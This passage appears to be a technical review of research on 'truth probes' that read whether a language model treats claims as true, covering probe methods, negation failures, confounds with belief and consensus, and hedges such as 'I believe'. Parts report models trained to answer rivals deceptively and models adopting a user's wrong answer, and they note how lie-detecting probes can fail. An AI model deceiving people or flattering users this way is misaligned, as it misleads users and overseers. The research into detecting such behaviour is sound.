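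Each recording is a list of a few thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. The researchers fit a classifier, called a probe, to most of the points, check it on the rest, and then test it on claims about another topic. The last test is the most informative, because a probe trained on claims about cities may have learned only which cities are in which countries.

With so many dimensions, a probe might also find a meaningless pattern. To check this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on claims about animals. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair backwards. The probes' AUROC was between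 0.50 and 0.58 on the random model and 1.0 on the real one. So training had put something into the activations that separates true claims about animals from false ones, although the control can't show what it is.

### Three ways to find a direction

Let h be the activations for a claim, after subtracting the average over all claims. A linear probe multiplies h by a list of weights w and adds up the results. Logistic regression turns that score into a probability:

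p(true | h) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

It chooses the w that minimises

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for claims labelled true and 0 for claims labelled false. The resulting w is a truth direction, the direction in activation space along which the probe separates true from false.

Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler method, mass-mean probing, which takes the average of the true claims minus the average of the false ones:

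θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Their reason was that logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates true from false claims in the training set, so its direction tilts to cancel out other features that happen to vary there. The tilt helps classify more claims of the same kind, and they apply a similar correction to θ for those claims. But the tilted direction may not be the one along which the model represents truth. In their tests, the uncorrected mass-mean direction carried over to new topics slightly better.

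Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses no labels. It takes pairs made up of a claim x⁺ and its negation x⁻, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and minimises

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to one. The second penalizes low confidence. Without it, a probe could output 0.5 for every claim and have no loss. The second term gives that probe a loss of 0.25 on every pair, compared with 0.01 for a probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1.

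The CCS loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true. A probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it has a loss of zero but is right only half the time. Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted each group's average activation before training the probe. This rules out that solution, but the probe can still learn any other feature that flips under negation. When the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B, their probes reached a low loss but only 50 to 57 percent accuracy, even with the averages subtracted.

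### A projection with numbers

Imagine a model with only two numbers per claim. The first responds to whether the claim is true, and the second to whether the city and the country in it belong together. Four training claims might look like this:

| Claim | Label | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1.2, 2.1) |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (0.8, 1.9) |
| Paris is in Spain | false | (−0.9, −2.2) |
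| Lima is in Chile | false | (−1.1, −1.8) |

The true claims average (1, 2) and the false ones (−1, −2), so the mass-mean direction is θ = (2, 4). Suppose "Oslo is in Norway" gives (0.7, 1.6). Its score is 2 × 0.7 + 4 × 1.6 = 7.8, which is above zero, so the probe classifies it as true. "Oslo is in Kenya", at (−1.0, −1.5), scores −8, so the probe classifies it as false.

The probe is right every time, but it relies mostly on the second number, which isn't about truth. The training set doesn't penalise this, because either number alone separates the four claims perfectly.

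### Labels that coincide

The same problem arises with a full training set. Suppose the set contains 1,000 claims about simple geography, and the model is right about all of them. We could label each claim by whether it is true, whether the model believes it, or whether most sources say it, and the labels would be identical. The fitting procedure receives only ones and zeros, so it returns the same weights whichever labeling we use. Perfect accuracy on more claims of this sort is equally good evidence that the probe reads truth, the model's beliefs, or what most sources say.

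Suppose we now add 50 claims about which the model's beliefs are false. Thirty are popular misconceptions that it learned from its sources. On the other 20, most sources are right but the model recalls them incorrectly. The table shows how accurate a perfect probe of each kind would look if we scored it against the truth.

| What the probe follows | 30 misconceptions | 20 misremembered facts | All 50 | All 1,050 |
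|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The model's belief | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95.2% |
| What most sources say | 0% | 100% | 40% | 97.1% |

The three probes score almost the same in the last column, so researchers need to report results on the 50 claims separately. It is also better to keep these claims for testing, because they would make up less than 5 percent of a training set, and a probe could get them all wrong with little effect on its overall training accuracy.

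Choosing the 50 requires some way of finding out what the model believes without using the probe. A workable stand-in is its default belief, the answer it gives consistently as the ordinary assistant when it has no incentive to lie. (Whether any such state deserves to be called a belief is a separate question.)

We shouldn't expect a probe to follow the truth on all 50, because it has only the model's activations to work with. If the model has stored nothing to suggest that X is true, the probe has nothing to find. A probe could be more accurate than the model's answers only where the model has information that doesn't reach those answers. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) gives some evidence that probes track the model's own judgment rather than the truth. It trained probes on ordinary true and false claims, then applied them to answers that the model had produced itself. The readings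 didn't always match whether an answer was correct, but they helped predict whether the model would take it back.

It is harder to rule out that truth probes learn "what most sources say". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation of why a model would represent truth. In its toy world, each training text makes two claims in a row, such as which countries two cities are in. A small share of the texts are unreliable, and errors in the two claims tend to occur together. A model therefore does better if it is less sure of the second country when the first is wrong, so it helps to track whether a text is truthful. But the right country is also the one that the training texts give most often. A model that tracked agreement with its training texts would do just as well, so the toy world can't be used to determine which of the two a model tracks. Real models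 learn by imitating human writing, and Bao and colleagues think truth probes probably capture an overlap between what is true and what people widely accept.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses a game to show how badly coinciding labels can mislead, and calls the situation perfect aliasing. The prompt states whether a flag is 0 or 1, and reward training taught Gemma 2 9B to give the true value to allies and the opposite value to rivals. In conversations with allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are therefore the same. A probe trained on those conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on conversations with rivals, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer, which is the opposite value there. The low score is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, where the two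 labels don't always match, recovered the true value perfectly.

The mixed training set had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The flag's value was also in the prompt, and the probe may have read a stored copy of it. But the ambiguity doesn't depend on either point. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, probes trained only on allies followed the truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. For one version of the prompt, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified Llama 3.1 8B's ally conversations perfectly. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. So when labels coincide, a probe may follow either one, and its accuracy on such data doesn't show which.

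The remedy is to find claims on which the labels differ. Marks and Tegmark did this for likelihood, since true sentences also tend to be likely. They trained probes on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes were poor at detecting truth, especially for negated claims, where the likelier wording tends to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) extends this with test sets in which truth conflicts with likelihood, with the beliefs of a character the model is playing, or with following an instruction. Truth is harder to separate from consensus because, as Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out, researchers can only use claims they can label with confidence, and those are mostly claims found in many textbooks.

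### Probes and the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that a small neural network could classify claims as true or false from the activations of OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model. Their dataset had about 6,000 sentences on six topics, and their probes did well on whichever topic was left out of training. Truth probes first visibly failed on negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes on LLaMA 30B and got similar results. They then negated the claims, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes they tested on negated claims did worse than chance. Performance was still poor when they added 550 negated claims about companies to the training set, along with the unnegated versions of the test claims. They concluded that the probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but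 not in slightly different ones.

The two-number model shows how a probe can do worse than chance. "Oslo is not in Kenya" is true, so its first number should be positive, but Oslo and Kenya don't belong together, so the second should be negative. If its activations are (0.9, −1.7), a probe with θ = (2, 4) gives a score of 1.8 − 6.8 = −5 and classifies the claim as false. It will get most negated claims wrong in the same way.

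Marks and Tegmark saw this kind of pattern in LLaMA-13B. The truth direction for claims about cities was roughly at right angles to the one for their negations, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite. They suggested that the model represents truth and other features whose relation to truth varies between datasets. If so, training on claims together with their opposites should help, and it did. In the two-number model, suppose that true negated claims average (1, −2) and false ones (−1, 2). Across plain and negated claims together, true claims then average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so the direction becomes (2, 0) and "Oslo is not in Kenya" scores 1.8.

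Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler gave the idea a more exact form in 2024. They proposed two directions, a general truth direction t_G and a polarity direction t_P. Roughly,

h ≈ τ t_G + τ p t_P

where τ is +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for claims without "not" and −1 for claims with it. For claims without "not", both terms point the same way, so a probe can use any mixture of the two. For negated claims the second term reverses, and a probe that relies on it is systematically wrong. This answers Levinstein and Herrmann's pessimism, at least in part, because a general truth direction can be there even though a badly trained probe misses it.

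Later work suggests that the polarity direction is a stage in the model's processing. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4, probes were almost perfect on claims about cities, but from layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on the negated claims was close to 0. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and his colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, the general direction came to account for more of the variation than the polarity direction, and probes began to classify negated claims correctly.

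The model matters too. Bao and colleagues trained probes on claims without "not" in six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a generous threshold, and used one layer per model. They used layer 12 for Llama 3.1 8B, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so a later layer might have done better. Still, failure on negated claims seems to depend on the model and the layer at least as much as on the type of probe.

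### New topics and new kinds of sentence

Some truth directions carry over to very different kinds of claims. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on number comparisons, and those probes classified Spanish translations with at least 92 percent accuracy. The two tasks have little in common apart from truth, so this is good evidence that the probes did not learn only about numbers. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple claims also worked above chance on claims joined by "and" or "or", and on exam and trivia questions paired with answers. They also used a probe to filter trivia answers generated by Llama 3.1 8B. About 55 percent of all the answers were correct, compared with 64 percent of those the probe accepted. The filter was useful, but more than a third of the answers it accepted were still wrong.

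Poulis and colleagues found limits on truth probes that have little to do with topic. A probe trained on claims such as "Paris is in France" did well on two such claims joined by "and", but much worse on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. Training on similar claims about only two cities didn't help. That probe scored 0.57 on the lists of five, while a probe trained on such lists scored 0.82, so the information was partly there but in a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with one operation did badly on arithmetic with two or three operations.

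They also added a question around the unchanged claim in some prompts, which began "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". For simple factual claims, the truth direction learned with this question was almost at right angles to the one learned without it, and at some layers a probe trained without the question did much worse on prompts that included it. A belief report also puts extra words around a claim, so a direction learned from plain claims may not mean the same thing there.

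Whether these results point to one truth direction or many depends partly on the test. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) reports that probes for the correctness of a model's answers generally failed on new tasks, and argues against a universal direction. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tests statements that look less and less like training text, and concludes that the separation of true from false relies on superficial resemblance to that text.

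Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer the best reconciliation so far in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They compared five kinds of truth, including truths of logic, ethics and fiction, and found that probes trained on one kind often transferred poorly to another. A probe trained on all five together performed well, so some direction must work for every kind. They also found directions that worked for only one kind or a few. A probe trained on one narrow dataset can use any of these directions, so its failure to transfer doesn't show that a general direction is missing. The joint probe's success rules out features specific to one kind of truth, but it doesn't separate truth from the model's belief or from consensus, because those can coincide in all five.

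### Claims that are neither true nor false to the model

A probe with two classes has no class for claims on which the model has no view. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The claim is false, but a model that never came across Bissau in training has no reason to reject it, so the label describes the researcher's knowledge rather than the model's. An ordinary truth probe doesn't distinguish not believing X from believing that X is false, the same confusion as in the case of Ben and Ann. A score in the middle doesn't solve this, because it could mean that the model has no opinion or that the probe doesn't work on that sentence.

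They propose that, relative to what a model has learned, X counts as true if the support for X reaches a threshold, false if the support for not-X reaches a threshold, and neither if both fall short. They tested this on 16 open models with claims about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The "neither" claims used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one probe to separate true claims from everything else, a second for false claims and a third for "neither", then combine the scores into three probabilities. Their method searches all the tokens in a sentence, because the evidence might appear at one word, such as a country's name, and fade before the full stop. Under standard statistical assumptions, the set of labels it returns is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. They found a third signal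 distinct from both true and false, and the signals for true and false weren't exact opposites. Common two-class probes failed to give a reliable direction that transferred, and in some settings did worse than asking the model directly.

But the third signal may reflect strange names rather than a lack of opinion, because every "neither" claim contains made-up words. Claims with familiar names but no truth value would help to separate the two explanations. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), by Samantha Dies, Courtney Maynard and the same two researchers, adds some from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and tests 21 models.

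Their question was how easily a model's verdict on true claims changes. They relabelled some of the "neither" claims as true, retrained the probe and measured

retraction rate = true claims accepted before but not after / true claims accepted before

They also put 100 of the same claims in a prompt and asked the model whether a real, true claim was correct. The median retraction rates for probes stayed below 0.08 in all three subjects, but the rates for the models' answers were much higher. With invented cities in the prompt, the median model stopped accepting about half of the true claims it had accepted before (0.51 and 0.53 for two ways of inventing names). The rate was 0.27 with fictional cities and 0.17 with only the claims that are correct within their stories.

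Relabelling a probe's training data doesn't change the model, so the low rates show only that true claims are easy to separate from invented ones in the same activations. The 100 extra claims in the prompt could have changed the activations as well as the answers, so the design doesn't support the conclusion that the model's representations are stable while its answers change. A fairer comparison would apply the original probe to the activations the model computes with those claims in the prompt.

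### Changing activations along the direction

A probe can also decode information that a model never uses. To check for this, researchers change the activations and watch what the model does. They add a multiple of the truth direction,

h′ = h + αθ

and let the model carry on from there. If the direction has no role in the model's judgment, its answer should stay much the same.

Marks and Tegmark shifted activations at a small group of places in their LLaMA models that earlier tests had picked out. Shifting them in the "true" direction made the models treat false statements in the prompt as true, and shifting them the other way made the models treat true statements as false. Mass-mean directions had more effect than directions from other methods, even though several kinds of probe were about equally accurate. Directions trained on city claims and their negations also had more effect than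 directions trained on narrower data. These results are considerably stronger evidence than accuracy, because they show that the models' judgments depend on something that lies along the direction.

Moving a model's activations along a probe's direction can change its answer without showing which feature caused the change. In the two-number model, moving along (2, 4) changes both numbers, so a change in the answer could come from either. The direction that decodes truth best also isn't always the one that influences the model most. Ying and colleagues found that directions specific to one kind of truth steered models more effectively than the general ones.

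Intervening along a probe's direction also doesn't, by itself, distinguish truth from other labels that coincide with it. If the direction stood for "most sources say X", and the model judged claims by what most sources say, moving activations along it would still change the model's answer from "false" to "true". An experimenter could make the same intervention and ask the model both "Is X true?" and "What do most sources say about X?" If only the first answer changed, the direction would probably not stand for consensus. If both changed, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might infer what sources say from what it takes to be true.

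## What does a truth probe read when the claim follows "I believe"?

Researchers usually train truth probes on standalone claims, such as "Paris is in Spain". These probes also give a score for "I believe that Paris is in Spain", but it isn't obvious whether that score reflects the claim about Paris, the report that the speaker believes it, or the speaker's caution.

It helps to distinguish whether the model's activations differ between "X" and "I believe X", whether they differ along the truth direction, and whether the model uses that difference when it answers. A linear truth probe can detect only a difference along the truth direction.

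### The activations always differ

The activations for "X" and "I believe X" must differ, because the words do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, for a model with random starting weights, the probability of two different prompts giving the same activations at the last token is zero. Among the closest pairs that *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) found in tests were two nearly identical pieces of code, the second with an extra line break at the end, and even their activations were clearly different. So a study could show that "X" and "I believe X" have different activations without showing anything about belief.

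A linear probe's score is s = w · h, which ignores any change in the activations h at right angles to w. Two averages describe what "I believe that" does to the scores:

shift = average of s("I believe X") − s("X") over all claims

gap = average s when X is true − average s when X is false

The shift shows whether adding "I believe that" raises or lowers the probe's scores. The gap shows whether the probe still separates true claims from false ones after those words, and researchers can compare it with the gap for plain claims.

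Neither average shows whether the model uses the difference. Testing that requires an intervention, such as the one Nguyen and Salim made on attention to the embedded claim.

### Four hypotheses

Suppose a probe separates true plain claims from false ones. Its score for "I believe X" might follow any of several things.

Under the embedded-claim hypothesis, "I believe that" doesn't affect the probe's score, which is high when X is true. Under the report hypothesis, the probe scores the whole sentence, so the score is high when the speaker believes X. Under the commitment hypothesis, the score depends on how firmly the speaker asserts X, so it is higher for "I'm certain that X" than for "I believe X", whether or not X is true.

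The probe's training set contained no sentences that begin with "I believe that", and the wording hypothesis is that the phrase disturbs the probe's scores only because it is unfamiliar. The phrase could shift all the scores by about the same amount, or it could scramble them so that they no longer depend on X.

| Is X true? | Does the speaker believe X? | Embedded claim | Report | Commitment | Wording (shift) | Wording (scramble) |
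|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | high | high | medium | high, plus the shift | no pattern |
| no | yes | low | high | medium | low, plus the shift | no pattern |
| yes | no | high | low | medium | high, plus the shift | no pattern |
| no | no | low | low | medium | low, plus the shift | no pattern |

The embedded-claim hypothesis and the report hypothesis make different predictions only in the middle rows. The commitment column is the same in every row because a liar who says "I believe X" publicly commits himself to X as much as an honest speaker does.

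A probe's scores can't depend on commitment alone, because the plain claims it separates into true and false all carry the same commitment. But the probe in the two-number model used two features at once, and a real probe might similarly mix truth with something that varies with commitment. If so, a hedge would lower every score and leave the gap between true and false claims unchanged. A shift caused by unfamiliar wording would have the same effect.

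Comparing several prefixes would help tell these explanations apart. If the speaker's commitment to the claim matters, scores should fall steadily from "I'm certain that" through "I believe that" to "I doubt that". "As it happens" is also three words long but leaves the speaker fully committed, so if it lowers scores as much as "I believe that" does, hedging is probably not the cause.

### "I don't believe X" and "I used to believe X"

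The rows in which the speaker doesn't believe X are hard to test, because "I believe that Ann is at home" on its own gives no sign that the speaker is insincere. The text has to include one, perhaps by explaining that the speaker, Ben, thinks Ann is at the office and wants to mislead Carla. That extra text could affect the probe, so the experiment also needs the plain claim, "Ann is at home", in the same story.

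Sentences without a story are simpler, and they can still distinguish between the hypotheses if the experimenter changes the prefix. A reader's only evidence of what the speaker believes is what he says, so if the report hypothesis is correct, the score should be high in every row of the next table.

| Sentence | Embedded claim | Report | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe that X" | high only if X is true | high | medium |
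| "I don't believe that X" | high only if X is true | high | low |
| "I used to believe that X" | high only if X is true | high | low |

"I don't believe that X" also tests a combination of the embedded-claim and commitment hypotheses. People usually read the sentence as a mild denial of X, so a probe that follows what the speaker puts forward would give it a low score when X is true and a high score when X is false. This is the reverse of the embedded-claim prediction.

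Many probes handle negation poorly, however, so the word "not" could itself cause a reversal. "I used to believe that X" is useful because it contains no "not" but still suggests that the speaker has given up the belief, although he could add "and I still do". The verb may also suggest doubt. If the doubt that Trott and colleagues associate with "thinks" affects the truth direction, "John thinks X" should score lower than "X" even when X is true.

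No published study appears to have compared a truth probe's scores for matched pairs of "X" and "I believe X". *Represented but misread* (2026) uses a design that could easily be adapted for this. It trains a probe on 748 pairs of statements about places, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact, and then applies the probe to a second set of negated statements of the same kind. The adapted experiment would put "I believe that" in front of each statement instead of negating it.

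Such a study would benefit from following Jayabahu's recommendation to score one fixed probe direction across all conditions and report the results beside those of probes retrained for each condition. If the fixed probe fails on "I believe X" and the retrained probe succeeds, the activations still encode whether X is true, but the fixed probe can't recover it.

### Where in the sentence the probe reads

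A token's activations can't reflect later words, so the position of the hedge matters. In "I believe that Ann is at home", the hedge comes before the claim and can affect every token of it. In "Ann is at home, I believe", the hedge can affect only the tokens after "home". The activations at "home" are identical to those in the plain claim, so a probe there must give the same score, whichever hypothesis is right.

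Urmson thought that putting "I believe" at the beginning or the end of a sentence made little difference to its meaning. If the probe's score at the final full stop depends on the sentence's meaning, it should therefore be similar for both orders. A large difference would suggest that the score depends on word order.

The best position to probe also depends on the question. *Represented but misread* takes activations from the last position in the prompt, where the model is about to respond. If a probe reads that position after "I believe that Paris is in Spain. Do I believe that Paris is in Spain?", a high score might mean that the report is true, or only that the model is about to answer "yes". Jayabahu recommends separating an answer's meaning from the symbol that expresses it. For example, an experimenter could make "A" mean "yes" in half the prompts and "no" in the other half.

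### "I'm 70% certain that..."

The closest thing to a direct test is Fajardo's *An Inside Look Into How LLMs Fail to Express Complete Certainty*, a 2024 student project from a Stanford course. Fajardo started from a finding by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues that models answer questions especially badly when a prompt makes them begin by expressing 0 or 100 percent certainty. He suspected that models confuse the two.

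To test this, he trained Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network, on their dataset, using activations from Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. He left out one topic at a time and tested the probe on sentences about that topic with a prefix such as "I'm 70% certain that". In a second version, he trained the probe on sentences with 24 other prefixes and tested it on the same percentage prefixes. The table shows average accuracy at layer 16, the best layer for plain claims.

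| Prefix in the test | Probe trained on plain claims | Probe trained on other prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 67.0% | not reported |
| "I'm 0% certain that" | 53.7% | 50.6% |
| "I'm 70% certain that" | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| "I'm 90% certain that" | 53.3% | 55.2% |
| "I'm 100% certain that" | 54.8% | 54.9% |

The probe trained on plain claims scored between 51 and 55 percent on the prefixed sentences across all five layers tested. Its score was almost the same whether the speaker claimed no certainty or complete certainty.

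The result counts against the simplest form of the embedded-claim hypothesis, which predicts about 67 percent with any prefix. It is much weaker evidence about the other hypotheses. If the score followed the report or the speaker's commitment, it wouldn't depend on X, so accuracy would be 50 percent. A scramble would also give 50 percent.

A shift in the probe's scores could also reduce its accuracy to chance. Suppose true plain claims score about 3 and false ones about −3, and the probe classifies anything above zero as true. If a prefix lowers every score by 4, true claims score about −1 and false ones about −7. The probe then classifies everything as false and is right half the time. It still ranks every true claim above every false one, so its AUROC would be 1.0, compared with 0.5 after a complete scramble. Fajardo reports only accuracy, so his results don't show whether the prefixes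 shifted the scores or scrambled them. The average score for each prefix would also have shown whether scores rise with the speaker's certainty.

His second version is more relevant here because its training prefixes included "I firmly believe that" and "I do not believe that". He reversed the label for prefixes that reject the claim, so "I do not believe that X" counted as true when X was false. Reversing the label trains the probe to follow what the speaker puts forward, but it also treats not believing X as believing that X is false. That is questionable for another of his prefixes, "I'm not convinced that", because someone can be unconvinced of X without believing it is false. He doesn't report how well the probe did with these prefixes on topics left out of training, which would have been the most relevant result.

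Fajardo tentatively concludes that Mistral 7B may understand what 100 percent certainty means, because this probe did about four or five points better on 70, 90 and 100 percent than on 0. That difference is weak evidence for his conclusion, and even weaker evidence for his suggestion that models may know they are lying when they answer wrongly with complete certainty. The project was not peer reviewed and used only one model. The probe was also weak even without a prefix, never exceeding 56 percent on claims about cities.

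Other work shows that unfamiliar wording can either shift a probe's scores or do something like scrambling them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe on plain text and applied it to the same kind of claim inside a chat format. The probe came close to the best result possible in that format, about 0.98. Only the scores' offset had changed, so the study reports gaps between scores rather than the scores themselves.

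By contrast, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that an "honesty direction" in models fine-tuned on wrong answers did little better than chance when the questions were reworded. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded versions. A constant shift in the scores can't cause that drop, because AUROC depends only on their ranking. The direction was not an ordinary truth direction, though, so the result is only a warning about what rewording can do.

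"I believe that" is also a common phrase, so adding it is a milder change than adding "I'm 70% certain that". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, to estimate how far a statement is from the training text. If unexpectedness explains the scrambling, "I believe that" should cause less of it than Fajardo's percentages, but nobody seems to have tested this.

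### "Alice thinks it is positive"

In an older experiment, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) put someone's opinion in the prompt and trained probes without labels. They gave Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, positive and negative film reviews. In one condition, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and copies. They followed each review with "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. Each prompt had two copies, one ending "What do you think? I think it is positive" and the other ending "What do you think? I think it is negative".

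They trained probes on these pairs without labels, using contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two simpler methods that look for the most prominent pattern. The probes mostly recovered whether the review was positive when the text didn't mention Alice, but recovered her opinion when it did. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained information about the review.

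Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS loss can't prevent this. Let f be any yes-or-no feature of a question q, coded as 1 or 0. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = f(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − f(q)

The loss for this probe is

[1 − f(q) − (1 − f(q))]² + min{f(q), 1 − f(q)}² = 0

The first term cancels, and the second is zero because either f(q) or 1 − f(q) is zero. So a probe that detects whether a prompt mentions bananas can have the same perfect loss as one that detects truth. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, many CCS probes learned to tell which word it was. The theorem shows that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found knowledge. It doesn't show that training will find a probe for an unrelated feature like the added word, or that a linear probe could detect such a feature.

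Farquhar and colleagues mention that the probes may have detected whether the last word of the prompt matched the word attributed to Alice, rather than what Alice believed. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the copy that ends in "positive" matches and the copy that ends in "negative" doesn't. If she thinks it is negative, the reverse is true. A probe that detected only this match would therefore predict Alice's opinion perfectly without containing anything about beliefs.

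Another possibility is that the probe tracked the truth of the belief report that ended the prompt, "I think it is positive". The prompt says that everyone copies Alice, so the "I" presumably does too, and the report is true exactly when Alice thinks the review is positive. A probe that tracked the report's truth would therefore also track Alice's opinion. The comparison prompt without Alice ended "the sentiment of this example is", with no "I think", so the two conditions differed in more than Alice's opinion. Keeping her opinion and changing only the ending would show whether "I think" mattered.

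*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy. The researchers average the activations for the two copies of each prompt, so the difference between the endings cancels out and Alice's opinion remains. They sort these averages into clusters, then subtract each cluster's mean activation, computed separately for each ending. In a cluster where Alice always says "positive", every copy ending in "positive" matches her opinion, so subtracting the mean removes the matching feature. The reviews still vary within the cluster, so information about them survives.

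In Mistral 7B, this raised the average accuracy of CCS probes on the reviews from 0.56 to 0.77, compared with 0.85 for a probe trained with labels. For one of the simpler methods, accuracy barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.69. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion distracted the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Only a few of the original CCS probes for Mistral 7B tracked her opinion, so most of the probes that failed on the reviews were not tracking it either. Probes tracked her opinion more often in the other models they tried, but the effect was still weaker than in Farquhar and colleagues' study.

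Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate what a model knows from what a character knows. When a prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, the simpler method's accuracy on a set of tricky claims rose from 0.66 to 0.79, with or without the clustering. But instructions to read each claim literally, without the professor, also gave 0.79, so the invented character probably didn't cause the rise.

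### When the text has already asserted something

"I believe X" can also affect how a model judges the next sentence. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using premises that the text either affirms or denies. In one example, the prompt says that the statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is correct or incorrect. The probe then scores an answer to a question about which month has the shortest period of daylight in New York.

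A model could take the prompt at its word, or it could rely on its own estimate of the premise and ignore what the prompt says about it. Write p(H) for the probe's score for the answer alone, p(H; Q) for its score after an affirmed premise, and p(H; ¬Q) for its score after a denied one. The effect of the premise is

PE = p(H; Q) − p(H)

and two error scores measure departures from the two policies:

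E3 = max{(p(H; ¬Q) − p(H)) / PE, 0}

E4 = |p(H; ¬Q) − p(H; Q)| / PE

E3 is zero if denying a supporting premise never makes the answer look more likely than it did with no premise, as we would expect from a model that treats the prompt as true. E4 is zero if it makes no difference whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise.

One probe on Llama 2 7B was trained on examples without premises. It gave answers that followed from the premises an average score of 0.50 when the premises were left out, 0.78 after affirmed premises and 0.59 after denied ones. On these averages, E3 is about 0.3 and E4 about 0.7, so the probe mostly, but not entirely, followed what the prompt said. The study's own figures differ because it averages the errors over individual examples. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, instruction tuning made the model accept assertions as stated more often.

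For the same Llama probe, replacing the premises with random characters changed the score about as much as a real premise did, so part of the effect had nothing to do with meaning. Random characters had roughly half as large an effect on a similar probe trained on examples with premises. Any study of "I believe X" needs a control of this kind.

Schouten and colleagues also showed that the model uses the information. When they moved Llama 2 13B's activations for affirmed premises towards "false" along the probe's direction, scores for answers that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points. So one sentence's position along a truth direction influences the positions of later sentences.

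None of their premises were belief reports, but the method would work well for testing them. An experimenter could begin a prompt with "Q", "I believe that Q" or "I used to believe that Q" and measure how much each changes the probe's score for H. The probe would always score H itself, which doesn't contain the unfamiliar prefix. If "I believe that Q" changed the score less than "Q" did, that would be evidence that the model treats the belief report as a weaker assertion.

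A user's stated belief can change a model's answers. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" in front of multiple-choice exam questions, always naming a wrong answer. On average, seven open models with at most about 8 billion parameters chose the user's answer 63.7 percent of the time. Claims of expertise made almost no difference, but "They believe" had less effect than "I believe". Both of these prompts name the same answer, so the models weren't just repeating a letter they had seen.

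Wang and colleagues also traced the effect through Llama 3.1 8B by applying the model's final output step to the activations at each layer. Up to about layer 10, the prompts with and without the opinion gave similar results. Between layers 16 and 19, the model came to favour the correct answer if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer if it did. Copying activations between the two prompts at critical layers reduced the agreement with users, so the difference in activations helped cause it. But the researchers measured which answer the model preferred rather than a truth probe's score, and a model could still represent X as false while it computes an answer that agrees with the user.

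*Not One Belief* (2026) fits a probe after the model's first answer in such a conversation, then keeps the probe fixed while the user speaks again. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. The user's assertion therefore doesn't seem to affect the reading unless the model accepts it, at least for short factual answers in this one model.

### Hedges in text embeddings

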